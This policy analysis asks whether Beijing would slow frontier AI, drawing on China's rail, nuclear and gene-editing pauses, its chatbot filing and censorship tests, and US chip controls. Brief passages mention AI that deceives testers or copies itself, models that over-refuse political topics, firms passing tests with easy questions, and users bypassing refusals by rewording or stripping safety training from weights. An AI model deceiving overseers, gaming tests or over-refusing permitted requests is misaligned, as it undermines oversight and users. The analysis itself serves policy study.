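The Party's propaganda department told newspapers not to question the official account or connect the crash with the development of high-speed rail. Many journalists, including some at state outlets, did so anyway. In a 2019 study of the episode, Zhang Tao of Henan University found that scraps of information from many sources had fed anxiety and rumour, which hampered the rescue and damaged the government's credibility. Zhang recommended an anonymous system for reporting accidents.

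Officials made several concessions within a week. Investigators had the remaining wreckage moved to a nearby station for examination, and the compensation for each death rose from a provisional 500,000 yuan to 915,000. It is hard to know how much the leadership would have done about the railways themselves if the public had been less angry.

### How far Beijing slowed the trains

The government reacted quickly. On 24 July the railway minister, Sheng Guangzu, apologised, ordered a two-month safety check and sacked three officials of the Shanghai Railway Bureau, which ran that stretch of track. The State Council set up an investigation the same day, and Premier Wen Jiabao visited Wenzhou on 28 July, according to the timeline in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011).

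The State Council took larger steps on 10 August, 18 days after the crash. China Daily's *Bullet trains told to reduce speed* (2011) reported that it lowered train speeds, stopped considering new rail projects, and ordered new safety assessments of approved projects that were not yet under construction. It also ordered inspections of lines in use and under construction and put the national work safety agency in charge of them, according to Xinhua's *China orders safety checks on high-speed rails* (2011). This meant that the railway ministry would not be the only body checking its own work.

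China slowed its 350 km/h trains to 300 km/h and its 250 km/h trains to 200 km/h, according to AsiaNews' *China now "admits" that high speed trains are not safe*. The Los Angeles Times' *China to slow its high-speed trains* called this the first across-the-board speed cut since the country began its railway expansion in 1997.

Speed had little to do with the accident, however. D301 was travelling at 99 km/h, which an ordinary train can easily reach. Lower speeds give drivers and equipment more margin for error, but they would not have made the signal at Wenzhou South show red. The State Council had chosen a measure that was easy to order and obvious to every passenger.

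The scrutiny also extended to faults unrelated to the crash. The day after the State Council met, the state-owned manufacturer CNR said it would recall 54 trains from the new Beijing–Shanghai line because suppliers had provided defective parts. It had already stopped delivering the model because of flaws in the automatic braking system. Progressive Railroading's *Chinese train manufacturer recalls high-speed trains* (2011) noted that a rival manufacturer had built both trains in the crash.

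The investigators published their report on 28 December, more than a month after the legal deadline, and held 54 officials responsible. Shine's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash* reports that they also criticised the railway ministry for its handling of the rescue and for releasing information too slowly. Several officials lost Party posts, but the government did not mention criminal charges over the crash.

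Caixin's *July 23 Train Crash Report Released* (2011) names the three people whom the investigators blamed most: the former railway minister Liu Zhijun, the ministry's deputy chief engineer Zhang Shuguang, and Ma Cheng, chairman of the company that supplied the signalling. Liu and Zhang had already lost their posts in a corruption case months before the crash, and Ma had died of a heart attack in August, before the report was released.

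This emphasis on individual blame is typical. Ma Ben and Cheng Haiman, two scholars of public administration, analysed official reports on China's most serious accidents and found that investigators concentrated on holding people accountable and did too little to learn from what had happened. They also found that China lacked independent investigators and that deadlines limited the depth of the reports. If an AI laboratory had a comparable accident, officials might punish its managers within days and take much longer to find out why the model had behaved as it did.

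### What had already begun before the crash

The railway slowdown began before the July crash, so the crash explains only part of it. In February 2011 the leadership removed Liu, the chief advocate of fast trains and fast construction, over corruption. His successor, Sheng, soon began to reverse his policies. In April Sheng announced that the fastest trains would slow to 300 km/h that summer, partly for safety and partly to save money. The Beijing–Shanghai line opened at the lower speed in June. In August the State Council mostly extended the policy Sheng had begun.

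This makes Wenzhou a weaker example of a disaster forcing Beijing to act. It also shows that Beijing can slow a prized technology without a disaster, if the official in charge of promoting it is removed and the successor has no stake in keeping up the old pace.

Debt was the other problem. By mid-2011 the railway ministry owed about 2 trillion yuan, close to 60% of the value of its assets, and the government was tightening credit across the economy to control inflation. Lenders became even more wary after the crash. Contractors stopped work on many lines that autumn because the ministry was not paying them, even where inspectors had found nothing wrong.

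Investment in railways fell by roughly 30 percent, from about 840 billion yuan in 2010 to about 590 billion in 2011. The crash, the debts and Liu's removal all contributed, and their effects cannot be cleanly separated. Safety probably determined the timing of the cuts, since AsiaNews reports that the 2.8 trillion yuan plan survived Liu's arrest and that the State Council put it under review only after the crash. Financial pressure probably determined the size of the cuts.

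The cuts to train speeds and rail investment did not last. As economic growth weakened in 2012, the government raised that year's rail budget several times. In March 2013 it abolished the railway ministry and separated the regulator from the company that runs the trains, probably the most useful safety reform of the episode. Investment passed 800 billion yuan again in 2014. By the end of that year China had about 16,000 kilometres of high-speed line, the length it had originally planned to reach in 2020. Trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line returned to 350 km/h in September 2017, using a new Chinese model called Fuxing.

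The leadership did slow railway building, which it valued highly, partly for safety reasons. But the pause lasted perhaps two or three years, and China still reached its goal six years early. An official who remembers this might find a pause in AI less frightening, since the railways made up all the lost ground. He or she might also expect any pause to end as soon as the economy needed help.

### Fukushima and the inland reactors

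On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Five days later the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants in China and ordered an inspection of all existing nuclear facilities, as Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011) reported, although nobody in China had been harmed and no Chinese reactor had failed. Operating reactors kept running, and builders mostly kept building the ones under construction. If Beijing treated AI the same way, it would let laboratories finish the models they were training but forbid them to start larger ones.

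The inspectors reported no major breaches of the safety rules. But when their report and a draft safety plan came before the State Council in February 2012, it approved neither and asked for changes. The Belfer Center's *China's nuclear energy industry one year after Fukushima* called this surprising. The decision is perhaps the best sign of real caution in the three cases, because the leaders could have accepted the report and ended the pause.

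In October 2012 the State Council approved the revised safety plan and formally lifted the suspension, but under strict conditions. Before Fukushima, some energy officials had expected China to start as many as 40 nuclear projects between 2011 and 2015. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012) reports that the government would allow only a small number by 2015, all on the coast. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* adds that developers could use only Generation-III designs, a newer type of reactor with better protection against a meltdown.

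The nuclear industry waited longer than the official dates suggest. In December 2014, the government was still only "set to resume" approvals for coastal plants, according to World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants*.

Inland plants fared worse than coastal ones. Before Fukushima, at least seven inland provinces had applied to host one. Critics worried that an accident could contaminate rivers that supply drinking water to millions. The most advanced projects included Taohuajiang in Hunan province, which dated from 2006 and was to have four large reactors costing 67 billion yuan. *Inland projects suspended in wake of Fukushima* (Jiang, 2012) reported that its owner had moved major equipment and staff to a coastal site by the end of 2012. The government had announced a delay until 2015, but by the mid-2020s it had still not approved a commercial inland plant, although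 it was approving about ten reactors a year on the coast.

Hunan and its neighbours had much the same interests as a city building a large AI data centre today, and they have waited 15 years. Local lobbying therefore does not always weaken a restriction, at least when developers can build the same thing elsewhere.

The nuclear pause is better evidence for restraint than the rail slowdown, because Beijing acted on a foreign accident and kept approvals frozen after its own inspectors had found nothing seriously wrong. But the pause posed little risk to the power supply, since nuclear plants supplied only about 2 percent of China's electricity in 2011 and coal could cover the shortfall.

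### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter immune cells. Their father had HIV, but the girls were not at high risk of catching it. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reports that other scientists condemned the experiment because it could introduce harmful mutations and offered little benefit.

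Within days, the government ordered He to stop. In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province announced that he had forged his ethics approval and had acted "for the pursuit of personal fame", according to Sixth Tone, and his university fired him. In December a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. By then a third edited baby had been born. The court gave two colleagues shorter sentences, one of them suspended, and fined them 1 million and 500,000 yuan. GEN's *CRISPR babies researcher He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison* adds that the authorities barred He from research on assisted reproduction.

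The charge did not fit the case well. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* explains that China had no law directly addressing the editing of human embryos, only scattered ministry rules that had fallen behind the science. After the punishment, in May 2020, the legislature adopted a civil code that requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. A criminal law amendment in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo in a person or an animal, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*.

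The ban is narrow. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, note that Chinese scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory, as long as nobody uses them to start a pregnancy. They may also use gene editing to treat patients, a field in which China is strong. Beijing outlawed the most alarming use of the technology and continued to support the rest. This fits the view that Beijing will control how AI is used but not how powerful it becomes.

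A later regulation goes further. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) of new biomedical technologies, which took effect in May 2026. It calls for a proper balance between "development and security", the formula that also appears in Chinese AI policy. But it then tells officials what to do when the two conflict:

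- Researchers must show in laboratory and animal studies that a technology is safe and effective before they try it on people.
- If the health ministry's experts find major technical or ethical risks in a trial, the ministry must end it.
- A hospital must end its own trial if "uncontrollable risks" arise, and report this within five working days.

China has nothing comparable for training AI models. This regulation would be a good starting point for drafting the "safety valve" that Zhou Hui has proposed for AI. The regulation's weak point is that a hospital's own committees approve a trial, and the hospital notifies the ministry afterwards.

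In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after an experimental gene-editing treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life. The hospital had used a provision that let it proceed without approval from national regulators. It later paid a modest fine to a local health authority, so some officials evidently knew about the death. The lead scientist did not mention the death in a paper in *Nature*, and the public learned of it in July 2026 from an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026).

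The authorities fired two researchers and disciplined several others only in November, after a government inquiry. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that the inquiry found the scientists had not flagged warning signs from a safety study in primates. The government had stopped He Jiankui within days of his announcing his experiment to the world. In this case the researchers and a hospital kept quiet, and more than six months passed without any public sanction. An AI company that discovers something alarming in its own model is more likely to keep quiet, as the hospital did, than to announce it.

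### How well the cases fit AI

| | High-speed rail | Nuclear power | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash in China, 40 deaths | Accident in Japan, no harm in China | Scientist's announcement, three births in all |
| Speed of response | Sackings in 1 day, halt to new approvals in 18 | Halt to new approvals in 5 days | Order to stop within days, prison sentence in 13 months |
| Length | Two to three years for construction, six for the top speed | 19 months formally, longer in practice; inland plants still waiting in the mid-2020s | No end date |
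| Lasting change | Separate regulator | Newer designs, coastal sites only | Crime to implant an edited embryo |

Beijing acted quickly in all three cases once it knew of a problem, and two of the three pauses outlasted the public alarm. That is more restraint than one would expect if Beijing always put development first.

But China already had the world's longest high-speed rail network, and no other country could overtake it while its trains ran at 300 km/h. A railway or reactor that opens two years late is about as useful as one that opens on time, but a frontier model delayed that long may be worth very little because competitors will have released several better ones. Beijing gave up even less in gene editing, since no country allows scientists to create edited babies.

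The harm was also easier to see. Photographs showed carriages hanging from the viaduct, and engineers could trace the accident to a fuse. A model that deceives its testers may leave no visible damage, and experts may disagree for months about whether it was dangerous. Even a severe nuclear accident has fairly well understood limits, while the damage from losing control of an AI system might have no such limits. That is a reason to stop earlier, but leaders would have to accept the argument before they had seen the damage.

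Railways and nuclear plants also need government approval before construction starts, so the State Council could easily halt new ones by refusing to approve them. Beijing can't use the filing system for AI models to block training in the same way, because filing comes after training.

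## Whether content controls already slow Chinese AI

The CAC's filing system lets the state examine almost every Chinese chatbot before the public can use it. The examination comes too late to block a model's training, but it may still slow developers, who have to prepare their data and models for it.

### How a chatbot gets approved

The basic rules are in China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general-purpose chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing.

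A technical standard gives the details. The first version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect that November.

For a company with its own model, approval works roughly like this:

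1. The company samples each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must leave out the whole source. It checks again after collection and filters what remains.
2. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
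3. The company builds a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and three banks of test questions. One has at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of the 31 listed risks. The others have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China at all.
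4. Testers put at least 1,000 questions from the largest bank to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be free of the listed risks. They also try at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.
5. The company writes an assessment report. Under the 2024 version, it could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and senior managers had to sign an in-house report.
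6. The company files the service through its provincial CAC office and files the algorithm separately with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement.
7. After launch, the company displays the model's name and filing number, updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly, and reassesses the model after important upgrades.

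A company that merely builds an app on someone else's approved model has a lighter duty and registers with the local CAC office.

Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported 346 filed services in March 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 by the end of that year. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Approvals rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. The CAC's announcement gives no figures for rejections or waiting times, so it is hard to tell how long the process delays a typical launch.

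### How the rules softened

The CAC published a draft of the interim measures on 11 April 2023. TAGAlliances, a network of professional firms, found the final text "softer and more business/innovation friendly", and Conventus Law also noted that the CAC had relaxed some requirements. The main changes were these:

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the mainland public |
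| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth and accuracy | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Retraining within three months | Retraining, with no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fines of its own; warnings, corrections and suspension |

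The draft would have put every provider in breach from the first day, because no company could have guaranteed that a language model's answers were true. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the NDRC, MIIT and MOST, which all promote technology, co-signed the final text. The government was also ending its crackdown on internet companies and wanted their help with a disappointing economic recovery. This suggests that concern for development shaped the rules. But while the regulators gave up demands about accuracy and deadlines, they largely kept the ban on politically dangerous content, which protects the Party's authority.

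The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda explain in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that even a company running an AI tool for its own employees generally falls outside the measures. A laboratory can therefore train its strongest model, test it and use it to write code for the next one without filing anything.

The technical standard also became less strict for developers in at least one respect. In the 2024 version, TC260 told companies not to train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read literally, this would have excluded Wikipedia, one of the most useful sources of clean text in any language. The 2025 version omits this clause. In a note to their English version, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter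 parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### The case that ideology slows development

People who think the content rules hold back Chinese AI can point to several drawbacks, including lost data. Because the 5 percent limit applies to a whole source, a company may have to give up a foreign forum's harmless discussions of chemistry and programming along with its political arguments. The limit covers 29 kinds of risk, including defamation and copyright infringement, so nonpolitical websites can also fail.

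Compliance also takes staff time. For a text model, companies must manually check at least 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. At two minutes each, that is about 187 hours, or nearly five weeks' work for one person. The total workload is larger because companies also have to filter the data, write the questions, keep monitors on duty and manually review all their safety training data. They may also need to repeat tests that the model fails.

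Delay could cost developers more than labour does. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so even a month spent waiting for approval would matter commercially. Developers may also hold back a feature because they are unsure of the rules. Zhu and Lü note, for example, that regulators have not specified exactly how much a company can retrain an approved model before it must file again.

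Companies also have reason to be overcautious. A chatbot that insults Xi could get its maker into serious trouble, while one that refuses a harmless history question mostly annoys the user. The 5 percent cap on wrongful refusals should limit this, but *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, says companies probably write the test questions themselves. They could pass with easy questions and still release a model that avoids many legitimate ones.

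### The case that it does not

Most of these burdens are small for a leading laboratory. Five or even fifty weeks of one person's time is trivial for a company with DeepSeek's funding. The burden is heavier for a small start-up, but it can avoid much of the work by building on an approved model. The growing number of approvals also makes it unlikely that the CAC is using the filing system to hold the industry back.

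Approval delays affect products more than research. A laboratory waiting for approval of one model can start training the next, and its researchers can use both.

Much of the political control also comes late in development. Companies first train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further to answer the way they want. They can also add filters to the finished service. CEIAS describes a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that compared DeepSeek's internal reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, so the model had evidently learned them, but it omitted or rewrote them in its answers. Another study CEIAS describes found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when people ran the downloaded model themselves, so filters on the company's website are not the only control.

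The best argument that content controls haven't slowed Chinese AI much is the quality of Chinese models. Companies that file under these rules have stayed within months of the American frontier, with less computing power. That would be hard to explain if the rules were a severe handicap, though Chinese models might have been even better without them.

### What studies of Chinese models have found

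Researchers have measured political censorship in Chinese models much more carefully than its effect on general ability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM, an early model from Zhipu, 10 percent. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

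One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models, although some Chinese models did no worse than the foreign ones.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the idea that Chinese models were simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the interim measures took effect. This fits the theory that regulation caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish a cause. Most of the models they tested also date from 2023.

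*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by giving ten models requests that differed only in the country or the kind of political activity. Chinese models refused substantially more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers were peaceful and supported the government. A general tendency to refuse sensitive requests would not explain these differences. The pattern matches earlier research on Chinese censors, which found that they worry more about collective action than about criticism.

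Content controls can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China or the Party's official line displaced a substantial part of the answer in 24 percent of English responses and 59 percent of Mandarin ones. Kimi K2.5 did this 83 percent of the time in Mandarin, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did it only about 14 percent of the time in either language. Their developers work under the same rules, so the difference probably reflects the companies' own choices about training and filtering. CEIAS asked each question only once, reached the models through an outside service that may have altered them, and used an AI model to score the answers.

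Foreign companies censor too. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models from six developers and found that American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' speech limits to users elsewhere. DeepSeek's refusal rate on ordinary material looks unremarkable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used Wikipedia articles and found that DeepSeek's refusal rate was 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, compared with 1.2 percent for GPT-5 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1.

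None of these studies found a general loss of ability, but none was designed to look for one. CEIAS got clear answers on subjects such as geography, education and most economic and technological matters. The closest evidence of a wider loss comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose work CEIAS summarises. DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. When researchers added a politically sensitive detail to the same programming task, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe flaws rose by up to 50 percent. Political training can therefore damage a useful skill, but in this case it did so only when a sensitive subject came up, so ordinary programming work is presumably unaffected.

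To measure the full effect of the rules, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether they follow the Chinese rules, then compare them on mathematics, science and programming. Until someone does that, the most reasonable estimate is that the rules make Chinese chatbots noticeably worse on political topics, somewhat slower to reach the public and very little weaker at anything else. The rules are therefore evidence that Beijing will accept worse products to keep control, but not that it will accept less capable frontier models.

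### Could the filing system test for dangerous capabilities?

The filing system might still matter for frontier safety if regulators could use it to test for something other than content. Public models must already go through it, and the interim measures let inspectors demand technical help and explanations of a company's training data and algorithms. Developers are used to writing question banks and meeting pass marks. The current standard even goes beyond content in places, requiring companies to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

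TC260 also came close to including frontier risks in the 2024 version of the standard. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for this. The 2025 version omits the passage, and none of its 31 risks covers these capabilities. TC260 may have decided that they belonged in its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework instead.

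Sheehan and Singer noted in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind America's. Copying the existing tests would not close that gap, because they mainly measure what a model says, and a dangerous-capability test has to measure what it can do. A model might refuse every question about nerve agents and still be able to explain how to make one. A user could then get the answer by finding the right wording, or by downloading the weights and removing the safety training. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the ones whose safeguards were hardest to bypass.

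The pass marks would also need to change. A regulator may reasonably decide to wait until after launch to fix a model that produces a slur or a false rumour in one answer in ten, but a model fails outright if one answer in ten gives workable instructions for spreading a pathogen. A proper test would need biologists and security experts to set difficult tasks, preferably for a version of the model without its usual refusals, and people outside the company should help mark the results.

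Regulators would have to find time for this as well. In September and October 2026 the CAC and its local offices completed 133 filings and 224 registrations, or about six a day. They were also running a campaign against AI misuse that began in April. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to Zhu and Lü, and failure to file was one of the campaign's main targets. Specialised CAC teams have audited models with a strong focus on their answers to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment finding cited by Pan and Xu. These teams have useful experience of testing models, but little of it would help them judge whether a model could design a virus.

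Frontier testing, however, could cover far fewer than 1,245 services. If China's seven leading developers each released four major models a year, testers would have 28 to examine, compared with about 600 filings a year at the current rate. The CAC could keep its content checks for everyone and send only the most capable models to a specialist laboratory. Its priorities are therefore a bigger obstacle than its workload. Officials will hear quickly if they approve a chatbot that praises the 1989 Tiananmen protesters, but they may never learn that they overlooked a model's dangerous biological skill.

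In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of China's general regulation on internet services, with a new section on AI that could start to change those priorities. Yicai reports that the draft would strengthen the response to "larger" safety risks from AI (较大安全风险), a phrase broad enough to cover dangerous capabilities. But CCTV reports that the draft still ties security assessments to a service's power to shape opinion or mobilise people. That test suits censorship but is a poor fit for frontier safety, because a model that only engineers use could be far more dangerous than a popular chatbot.

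Beijing would need a rule triggered by what a model can do, whether or not the public has access to it. Version 2.0 of TC260's Framework offers a start by grading AI risks partly by a system's "level of intelligence". Regulators could require an outside examination of models above a certain grade before a company uses them internally. To do that, they would have to narrow the research exemption they added in 2023 to help the industry grow.

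## How American chip controls affect Beijing's appetite for restraint

China's content rules only slightly reduce the capabilities of its best models. American export controls reduce them more, because they limit the chips Chinese laboratories use to train and run those models. Washington imposes these controls, so they are not restraint by Beijing, but they affect what China would give up by restraining AI development and what it might get in return.

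### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exports of certain advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, has since expanded the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it extended them to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

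American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to fit under the American limits, but it reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

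A larger concession followed Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea that October. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

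Beijing then held up the purchases itself, restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

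Two days later, a BIS rule on rented computing took effect. Until then, a Chinese company could use restricted chips by renting them in a foreign data centre. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls this way. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the H100's published specifications, while developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions. BIS also extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

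Congress may go further and ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach this ban and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill.

In early December 2026, a Chinese laboratory that wants more computing power has these options:

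| Source of computing power | Position |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | Closed; Congress is close to writing a ban into law |
| Nvidia H200 chips | Washington may grant a licence, but Beijing limits imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Chips rented abroad | Open for small amounts; suppliers need a licence above the threshold |
| Huawei Ascend chips | Open, but in short supply |

China also cannot buy the advanced lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the densest circuits. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Chinese versions only after 2030.

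### How much computing power China has

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest data centres in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it holds about 113,000 working Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

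The method leaves a wide margin of error, so Cottier and Bye give a range for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will not reach 141,000 H100s until early 2028.

The gap in chip production is larger still. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei's 2026 chips would therefore provide roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand.

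But Huawei supplies only part of the computing power that Chinese companies use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign computing power that China rents this year at the equivalent of 1 million H100s. That is about twelve times Horinger's computing power, and probably more than that of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out before the BIS rule. Chinese companies also get chips through smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of over 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), compared with about 0.17 gigawatts for Horinger's AI chips.

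So far, Chinese chips are most useful for running finished models. In December 2026 the news site TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* considers important enough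 to need technical checking.

### Does scarcity do Beijing's work for it?

If Chinese laboratories cannot get enough chips, they will train smaller models or delay training, whatever Beijing thinks about safety. Some people therefore see American chip controls as a substitute for Chinese restraint.

Chip scarcity is affecting decisions. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But the effect on China's best models has been modest. They are only three to eight months behind America's, while Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. Rented and smuggled chips, distillation, and more efficient training methods each account for part of the difference. The November rule targets the largest of these sources, so 2027 will be a better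 test of this mechanism than any previous year.

Some of the scarcity is also Beijing's own choice. An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong had more than seven times the capacity of Horinger. Chinese companies wanted them and Washington had allowed the sale, but Beijing held most of them back. It accepted slower progress now for a goal it considered more important, which is evidence against the view that it will never slow its own laboratories.

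The leadership's goal in the H200 decision was independence from American suppliers, not safety. Officials presumably expect a stronger domestic chip industry to lead to more powerful Chinese models later. The decision shows that the leadership can put frontier developers at a disadvantage, but not that it would do so out of fear of AI.

Washington's rule on rented chips could make a future halt easier for Beijing to enforce by closing off one way for Chinese laboratories to evade it. SemiAnalysis expects the laboratories to move training to China and run finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Chinese officials would struggle to inspect or stop training runs in Malaysia, but a data centre in Inner Mongolia depends on a Chinese grid company for its electricity.

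### What a six-month pause would cost

Being behind is supposed to make a pause less attractive to China, because it would leave the country stuck in second place. That depends partly on whether the United States pauses too. Suppose both countries gain one month of capability for every month they train, make no progress while paused, and cannot copy each other. A six-month pause by China alone would then widen the gap by six months, while a joint pause would leave it unchanged.

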